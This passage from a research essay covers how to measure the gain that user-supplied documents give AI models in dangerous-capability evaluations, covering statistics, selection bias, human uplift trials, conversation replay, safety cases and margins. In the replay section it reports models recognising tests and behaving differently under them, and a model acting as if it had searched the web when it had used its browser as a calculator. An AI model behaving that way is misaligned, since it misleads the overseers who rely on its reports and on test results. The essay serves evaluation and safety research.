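Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how small a difference between two models can be detected on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. For a typical pair of models that each get about half the questions right, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared different models, whereas here the evaluator compares one model with and without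 the material. Pairing should therefore work even better, unless the material helps on some tasks and misleads the model on others, in which case the evaluator will need more tasks as well as more runs.

The standard error should account for tasks that share a document. If a manual helps with one question about calibration, it may well help with the next four questions about the same machine, so the five results are not independent evidence. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, in which many questions concern the same passage. If the 100 tasks in the invented example came from 20 manuals, with five tasks each, and the five always changed together, the standard error would be about 12 points instead of 5.4. Adding manuals would then reduce the error far more than adding questions about the manuals already in the test.

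Evaluators can check the whole procedure with little extra effort by running the version without material twice and analysing the second run as if it had material. The apparent gain should be close to zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, adapted from an earlier method that also included cases with a known effect. For user-supplied material, a document that states the answer outright could serve as such a case. If that document produces no gain, the harness may be truncating it or failing to load it.

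*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the 5.4 points in the example were too small by that much, the true figure would be between 9 and 13.5 points. At 13.5 points, the 95% interval would include zero. Prompts and automatic graders also add variation, so an evaluator should test more than one wording of the instructions and check a sample of the grades by hand, preferably without knowing which answers came from the runs with material.

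An evaluator who tests five conditions, such as different amounts and forms of material, has ten pairs to compare, and one pair could easily look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to any number of models that have answered the same questions. One model under five conditions produces the same kind of data, so the evaluator can first test whether the conditions differ at all and then compare individual pairs.

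### Why the best of many prompts looks better than it is

The International Network calls tuning on the data used for the final result "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. Simple arithmetic shows how large the error can be. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 versions of some material on the same 100 tasks, and none of them has any effect. The model's true success rate is 50% throughout, with tasks again ranging evenly from impossible to certain. Luck in the model's answers then gives each version's score a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The highest of 20 such scores lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate:

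50 + 1.87 × 4.1 ≈ 57.6

A single run without material averages 50%, so useless material appears to add almost 8 points. With 200 versions, which a program can easily generate, the apparent gain is about 11 points.

Averaging repeated runs reduces this kind of luck, but a version may also win because it suits these tasks. For instance, a checklist that starts with the enzyme as the suspected fault will do well if the test contains many faulty enzymes. More runs on the same tasks wouldn't reveal this, so the evaluator has to test the winning version on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

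Choosing examples this way can do worse than choosing them at random, as Schoch and Ji found. After their main experiment, they picked the six examples with the highest average scores and the six with the lowest, and tested each group on one language task with the largest model. The best six beat using no examples, and their order hardly mattered. But once the prompt contained more than one example, a random selection did better still. Schoch and Ji had not expected this and do not explain it. Selection worked better with Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it is still worth trying, with a random selection in the final comparison as a control.

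Choosing the best attempt on the test itself is legitimate only when a real attacker could also tell which attempt succeeded. For example, an attacker who can see whether an exploit works may try 20 prompts on the real target and keep the one that succeeds. The evaluator can then report the share of tasks solved in at least one of 20 attempts, as long as the condition without material also gets 20 attempts. Otherwise, the measured gain would include the effect of the extra attempts.

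Selection can also make a score too low. Carro and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to report the tests on which their systems look good. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, developers usually prefer a low score, so a developer might stop testing after one form of material didn't help, or publish only the result for that form. Registering the list of versions before the test makes such omissions visible, whether the developer prefers a high or a low score.

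### Subtracting what people can do alone

A 25-point gain for the model may not mean 25 points of added risk, because a person with the same files might have succeeded without the model. Evaluators can check this by measuring how well people do with the files but without the model. The invented numbers below continue the example and assume, for simplicity, that people with the model do exactly as well as the model did alone, although novices in real trials often did worse.

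| | Without material | With material | Effect of the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| People with the model | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Uplift | 20 points | 30 points | 10 points |

The missed uplift is the bottom right figure:

*M* = (55 − 30) − (25 − 10) = 10 points

The objection is correct for 15 of the 25 points, because the files would have helped people by that much without the model. Reporting the whole context gain as added risk would therefore overstate the problem. The remaining 10 points come from the model making better use of the files than people could.

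The result depends heavily on how much the files help people who don't have the model. If those people stayed at 10% with the files, all 25 points would be missed uplift. If the files raised them to 50%, missed uplift would be 25 − 40 = −15 points, and a test without the files would have overstated how much the model helps people who have them. This might well happen when an expert team supplies its own procedures, which it can follow without the model. But the same team might be unable to find the pattern in ten years of its own measurements, and the model could help a great deal with that. Evaluators should therefore calculate missed uplift separately for each tier and each kind of material.

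A developer deciding on safeguards also needs the uplift with material, which is 30 points here, because it measures the help a user with files gets. The missed uplift of 10 points is more useful to the test's designers, because it measures how much uplift their usual version misses.

Measuring missed uplift takes many participants because it combines four success rates, each with its own error. If each participant attempted one task in one of four groups, the trial would need about 580 people per group, or some 2,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10 points at the usual 5% significance level. The laboratory trial with novices had 153. Having each participant attempt several tasks under different conditions reduces the number considerably. Each attempt needs a new task, because participants would still remember any manual they had read for an earlier one.

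For this reason, the trial with people comes late in the protocol. Tests of the model alone are easy enough to repeat across many tasks and kinds of material, so an evaluator can use them to find the few cases in which the material helped the model most, and recruit people only for those. This method could miss material that helps a person and a model together but does little for the model alone, such as photographs that only a specialist knows how to describe. Including a few cases chosen by specialists would partly reduce this problem.

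### Points, normalised gain and training compute

Percentage points are the easiest unit to understand, but they make gains look small on a test that the model already does well on. A rise from 90% to 97% is only 7 points, yet it removes 70% of the failures. Its normalised gain is almost twice that of the 25-point rise in the example. Which figure matters more depends on the task. If a single failure ruins a long project, removing most of the failures could turn a plan that usually breaks down into one that usually works. Evaluators should always publish both success rates, because readers can calculate either unit from them.

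A third unit expresses a gain as the extra training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) that would have produced it. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the material, and a similar model would need compute *kC* to reach that score without it, the compute-equivalent gain is *k*. A 2023 estimate, which the AI Security Institute still quotes, put the improvement from elicitation techniques at 5 to 20 times the training compute. The estimate is now mainly of historical value. It gave developers an early reason to leave a margin for improvements made after training, but it covered techniques in general, such as prompting and tools, and the models of that time.

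Expressing the gain as a multiple of compute is hard because the conversion depends on how quickly scores on a particular test rise with compute. If each doubling of compute adds 5 points, a gain of 25 points equals five doublings, or 32 times the compute. If each doubling adds 10 points, the same gain equals two and a half doublings, or less than 6 times the compute. To measure this rate, an evaluator would need several similar models of different sizes, which few people outside the large developers have.

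Some material has no compute-equivalent gain. More training of the same kind might teach a model to reason as well without a checklist as it now does with one, but no amount of training on public text will teach it the result of a laboratory's unpublished experiment. A compute-equivalent figure for a private document would suggest that the next, larger model will perform as well without the document, when it may still need it.

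### Prompt optimisation and outside contributors

The hardest step in practice is the third, collecting realistic material. Prompt optimisation, in which a program or a second model repeatedly rewrites the instructions, tests each version and keeps those that score best, might seem to avoid this step. The International Network accepts it as an alternative to manual work but gives no figures for how much it improves performance.

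Related methods, such as automatic advice and self-written skills, had mixed results. Optimisation can help an evaluator arrange the material well, but it can't supply facts the model lacks. It also tests more versions than a person would, so held-out tasks matter more for it than for any other method.

People who do the work every day have the real examples and documents. SkillsBench showed how useful their material can be, but it used tasks chosen because written procedures would help. A laboratory or security company that contributes to a dangerous-capability evaluation should supply an ordinary sample of its files as well as its best ones, or the evaluation will measure the gain only in the most favourable case.

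Outside evaluators would also need better access than they usually get. Charnock and colleagues report that some have only days with a model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more than 20 working days, evaluators could design their own tests, correct mistakes and run the tests again. Wider access has drawbacks for the developer, whose staff have to supervise the work. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses could also misuse it or leak what they learn about its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and on-site review rooms, can address most of these problems.

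User material is harder to handle than an ordinary outside test because the contributor also needs protection. A company may not want the developer to see its procedures, and the developer does not want the company to see an unreleased model's internals. One solution, proposed here, is for the contributor to run the tasks in its own offices through a restricted connection and send back only the paired results, provided that the developer agrees to keep no copy of the prompts. Secure enclaves, which are isolated hardware environments for sensitive data, might eventually protect both sides, but at present they require all parties to be online at the same time.

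### Replaying real conversations

Developers already have a large amount of user-supplied material in people's conversations with their models. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way to use these conversations to predict a model's misbehaviour before release, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers later compared these predictions with what happened after release.

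The replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of a disallowed kind of content changed by at least half between models, the replay was right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. It was much worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst error was for cases where a model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test environment and the real product, which better engineering could reduce.

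The most encouraging result for evaluators of user material is that GPT-5.2 rarely classified replayed conversations as tests. When asked, it classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 98.9 to 100% of runs from ordinary tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and real users' messages largely remove the clues that a conversation is a test.

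However, the study left out much of the material that a dangerous-capability evaluation would need. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons, and all traffic from business customers, OpenAI's programming tool Codex and software that calls the models directly. They also used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. Pasted text remained, but a specialist's spreadsheets, code repositories and laboratory records would mostly be missing. The study also measured how often models misbehave rather than how much they can help someone achieve.

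In a second experiment, which included the files, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, using the complete code as it stood at the time. Another model imitated the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the code, the original session, past tool responses and read-only network services, a model trying to tell the replayed session from the real one picked the replay as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. OpenAI has since used the same approach before a release, and found in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

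A developer could adapt replay to measure context gain by selecting conversations in which the user pasted a document or a solved case, then having the model answer once with that material and once without it (proposed here). This would give a paired comparison on authentic material. Grading would be difficult because real questions come without an answer key, and some questions ("what went wrong in this run?") are meaningless without the material. Software that removes identifying details may also remove the sample names and dates that made a record useful. Dangerous requests are also rare, and Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. Replay is therefore better for learning what ordinary specialists supply, and in what form, than for measuring help with weapons directly. Evaluators could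 then build harmless test material on the same pattern.

Only the developers can do most of this, because real conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges, and companies usually cannot share them with outside researchers. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right about which of two models would do better in 64% of cases. This is useful to outsiders who want to compare misbehaviour across companies. Williams and colleagues hope for newer public collections with more tool use, and an evaluator of user material would also want them to include files. Specialists might agree to share a conversation about a spreadsheet formula,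 but they have the strongest reasons to keep private the unpublished results and in-house procedures that matter most for this question.

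## Whether testing can bound what users will supply

Evaluators will never collect every file that specialists keep private, so some users will always have material that no test included. A test score gives a lower bound on what the model can do. Developers also want an upper bound, a level that no user will exceed, and researchers disagree about whether testing can provide one.

### The argument that tests give only lower bounds

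Barnett and Thiergart think testing cannot bound how much performance users will gain from the material they supply. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance, so a failed task shows only that the methods they tried did not work. Statistics can help predict results on similar questions. For example, a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on more questions of the same kind. But attackers do not draw their tasks from that set, and the files they supply change the tasks further.

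METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, found that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than the best public models METR had tested. But METR "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities.

Barnett and Thiergart's point about in-context learning applies even to a model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task, because a small improvement in each part can greatly improve the whole. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, all of which must work, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It then completes the project 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. Manuals that raised each step to 95% would raise the whole project to about 60%. The filtered biology models could answer questions from an abstract that they could not answer from memory, which shows that a document can supply a single missing fact, but nobody has shown the same for a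 complete dangerous project.

The argument is weaker for misuse than for AI systems that act on their own. Barnett and Thiergart accept that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people can get a model to do. Evaluators who were better at this than every attacker could in principle assess the risk, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that any current evaluation meets that condition. The dispute about user-supplied material is therefore mostly about who has which files, which evaluators can investigate.

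### Comparing testers with the users they stand in for

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound only for a particular deployment. The testers must be at least as dangerous as the people they stand in for, and the model and its surroundings must stay fixed. If the model or its surroundings change, the developer runs the tests again.

Redwood Research compares testers and users on labour and skill, and the material users supply adds a third point of comparison. A lone novice has mostly public documents, which testers can also download, so a large and competent testing team should still have the advantage. To match a technician in an ordinary workplace, testers can buy the same manuals and hire somebody from the trade. They may be unable to match a specialist team with an unpublished protocol. If what they lack is the result of a year's experiments,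 hiring fifty more contractors would help little, and recruiting specialists who bring their own records would help more.

Governments are even harder for evaluators to match. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but perhaps not states. States' abilities are classified, so evaluators may not know how far behind they are. But a capable group may find it easier to do the work itself than to spend months getting help from a model, unless the model offers something new or saves enough labour. The comparison between evaluators and users is therefore least reliable for the users with the best material, though some of them gain little from the model.

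Rerunning the tests works best for public material, because testers can get it as soon as attackers can. Testers have no such access to a laboratory's private notes, and laboratories don't announce when they have finished a useful set. A developer that hosts its model on its own servers can learn something from what users paste and upload. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists privacy-preserving logs of inputs and outputs as an example of monitoring after release, along with watching software repositories and public forums. A developer that noticed a well-made attack procedure spreading on a forum could add it to the tests within days.

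### Hosted models and released weights

Retesting reduces risk only if the developer can act on the result. If a hosted model does much better with newly available material, the developer can strengthen its safeguards, limit who may use it or withdraw it. Signatories to the European Commission's code commit to such steps when they find a risk unacceptable or can foresee that it soon will be.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them, whatever the developer decides later. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, treats the reversibility of a deployment as a factor in when to test. People with the weights can also train the model on more of their own documents than would fit in a prompt. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble testers to stand in for the entire machine-learning research community.

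The same score can therefore require very different safety margins. Suppose the best available user material adds another 5 percentage points to a model's score every six months. A developer that hosts the model and retests it every six months needs a margin of 5 points, but one that releases weights people will use for three years needs 30. These figures are invented, and developers would have to measure the real rate. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, recommended tracking the growth of such gains for this reason.

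Tests of hosted models can also give some warning about open ones. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a hosted model becomes dangerous when given a certain kind of document, an open model that people can download may become dangerous in the same way within a year.

A developer that hosts its model may still respond too late. An attack may happen before anyone notices the new material, and a company has strong commercial reasons to keep a popular model running. If someone steals the weights, the developer also loses control of the model. Barnett and Thiergart therefore require good security for any argument that relies on testers having tools or access that attackers lack.

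### Elicitation in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards. For ordinary kinds of attack, the argument has four steps:

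1. The developer describes a threat by its attacker, method and target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. It chooses proxy tasks and sets a limit on each. A score above the limit would mean that the model could raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up.
3. It tests the model and shows that the scores stay below the limits.
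4. It argues that the tasks were realistic and that the testers got enough out of the model for the scores to count.

User-supplied material matters most in the fourth step. Goemans and colleagues require more thorough elicitation when the attacker is more sophisticated. At the highest standard, testers keep improving the prompts, tools and training on practice tasks until they see no more avoidable failures and further work brings little improvement.

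They also list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. One is that a state may have a private database of software flaws and could use it to train the model on better demonstrations than the evaluator has. An attacker could also let an agent search that database while it works. Another defeater is that the evaluator's demonstrations may not suit the model, which might succeed with a different strategy. In that case, poor results after training on them are weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

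Goemans and colleagues propose handling the private database by setting the limits conservatively, which is reasonable, but they do not say how conservative the limits should be. Sorting attackers by skill also overlooks that documents can move between tiers. A non-expert who obtains an expert's written procedure is still a non-expert, but may get much more from the model. The safety case could include a separate claim, proposed here, that the testers had whatever material this attacker could plausibly get. The evidence would be a list of the files and the scores with and without them.

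Such a claim could greatly reduce confidence in the whole argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a fragment of the cyber template with seven parts, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the fragment, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If the developer were only 80% confident that the testers had the right material, and 99.3% confident in each of the other six parts, its overall confidence would fall to 0.8 × 0.993⁶ ≈ 77%, assuming the parts are independent. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer might do better with several different arguments for the same claim, or with a more modest claim. A more modest claim here might be that the model is safe for people who have only public documents. The developer would then need other protections against everyone else.

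### Working out a safety margin

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, accept that tests may underestimate a model's capabilities, but argue that policymakers can treat a score as a lower bound and leave a conservative margin above it.

An example from Bowen and colleagues shows that whether a model passes can depend on the limit chosen. On a multiple-choice test of chemistry related to weapons, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70 and 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. With a limit of 60%, Claude and Gemini would pass, and Bowen and colleagues suggest that they might be safe even as open-weight models. With a limit of 80%, all four might be suitable for deployment. Both limits were only illustrations. But a gain of 5 percentage points from user-supplied material would bring Claude to the 60%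 limit, and the test included no such material, so it did not measure this gain.

In METR's example protocol (2024), the evaluator measures a score, adjusts it by a margin for improvements that others could plausibly make, and compares the result with the limit. METR tried to measure the size of such improvements in a companion experiment (2024). OpenAI's training after the initial phase had raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of computer tasks from 5% to 30%. METR's own prompts, tools and selection among possible actions raised it to 38%, though this further gain could be due to chance. METR warned that its choice of tasks might have exaggerated the gains and that its limited access to the model might have hidden others. The 8-point gain would be a poor margin for user-supplied material in any case, because METR did not add users' documents.

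A developer could measure the gains from such material directly. Suppose it will restrict any model that reaches 60% on a test, and the new model scores 40% without user material. The numbers below are invented:

| User and added material | Context gain | Score with material |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with a public manual | 2 points | 42% |
| Novice with an expert's written procedure | 12 points | 52% |
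| Technician with workplace manuals | 6 points | 46% |
| Technician with old solved cases | −5 points | 35% |
| Specialist team with records of failed attempts | 30 points | 70% |

If the developer used the average gain of 9 points as the margin, the adjusted score would be 49% and the model would pass comfortably, even though the specialist team reaches 70%. The technician's loss does not offset the team's gain, because they are different people, and the technician can leave the solved cases out of the next prompt. An average over tasks has the same fault, because attackers can choose the tasks on which their material helps. In SkillsBench, the cybersecurity gain came entirely from two of seven tasks. Davidson and colleagues also noted that the gain from a single improvement is often narrow.

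The developer should therefore make a separate decision for each kind of user. Once it has tested the specialists' records, the 30 points are part of the result, so the margin only has to cover the remaining uncertainty, including chance in the test itself. If the test has 100 tasks, the 95% interval around the score of 52% for a novice with an expert's procedure runs from about 42% to 62%, which includes the limit. METR's rule for such a case is to run more tests until the interval lies below the limit, or to treat the model as above it.

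### Material that nobody has tested

A margin also has to allow for files better than any the evaluator collected. Suppose a share *q* of potential attackers have material that would take the model over the limit. If *n* of them try, each with independent material, the chance that at least one has such material is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 1% of attackers would supply a given kind of material, the chance that at least one does is about 10% among ten attackers and 95% among 300. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a formula of the same form for the chance that at least one of many questions put to a model exceeds a chosen level of risk.

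A small sample gives little information about the share of user-supplied material that would take a model over the limit. If none of ten independent samples does so, the share could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). To show that it is below 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 samples, none of which takes the model over the limit. Few evaluators could collect that many sets of laboratory records.

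Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest values observed to predict still larger ones, might allow smaller samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tested it on misuse questions, using 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst case among as many as 90,000. The average error was 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.37 for a simpler statistical method. For the worst of 10,000 questions, the error fell from 2.15 with 100 test questions to 1.29 with 1,000. Even if these are natural logarithms, an error of 1.29 is a factor of more than three.

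Both papers forecast the effects of questions, but the effects of users' files may be harder to predict. The method assumes that future cases resemble the ones in the sample, and an evaluator can learn almost nothing about unpublished failures from a sample of published manuals. The method also assumes that cases are independent, which can be false because one person can post an unusually good procedure for everyone else to use.

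However, the margin should depend on more than the worst imaginable file. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits for misuse should depend on expected harm and take account of how the developer releases the model. A 12-point gain from a procedure that anyone can download might add more expected harm than a 30-point gain that only a handful of laboratories could obtain, especially if those laboratories could succeed without the model. Calculating expected harm requires estimates of how much the model helps at each stage of an attack, and researchers still lack good estimates for biological weapons.

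### The cost of too large a margin

In the invented example, a developer might assume that every user could get the largest measured gain. With a limit of 60% and a margin of 30 points, it would restrict any model that scored 30% without user material. Guessing gives 25% on a test with four options per question, so a model with that score would have hardly any knowledge of chemistry. The developer would restrict it because a few specialists could supply the rest.

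Most people with good material are legitimate users. A researcher with a year of notes on a virus is far more likely to be working on a vaccine than on a weapon, and an engineer who uploads a vulnerability report is usually trying to fix the flaw. A safety margin that blocks them would certainly prevent useful work, while the evidence for the risk it reduces may be one small test. Goemans and colleagues leave this trade-off out of their safety case template because they assume that somebody else has already weighed the benefits when deciding how much risk is acceptable. The EU code calls for measures in proportion to the risk, and encourages ways of reducing biological risks that don't unduly reduce useful biomedical abilities.

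One solution is to set different limits for different users. The code's examples of safeguards include restricting access to vetted users at first and widening it as monitoring results come in. But the vetted users may include the specialists with the best files, who would get the most capability from the model. The quality of the vetting therefore matters as much as the size of the margin.

METR also advised against expensive precautions after an uncertain early warning. It thought the developer should often pause and build a better evaluation, because the risk might not be real. But it recognised that a company under commercial pressure could design the new test to get the answer it wanted. Barnett and Thiergart fear that companies will dismiss a warning by calling the science immature, and they want developers to keep to conservative limits until they have a stronger safety case. A developer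 could meet both concerns by publishing in advance what evidence would lift a restriction, such as a trial showing that people with the same files do nearly as well without the model (proposed here).

A developer that hosts its model can also replace some of the margin with a commitment to retest. Under the EU code, a developer must report the foreseeable conditions in which its justification for release would no longer hold. It could list the kinds of material it did not test, such as a leaked protocol or a public collection of expert procedures, and commit to new tests if such material appears. A developer that releases the model's weights would have to allow for that material before release.
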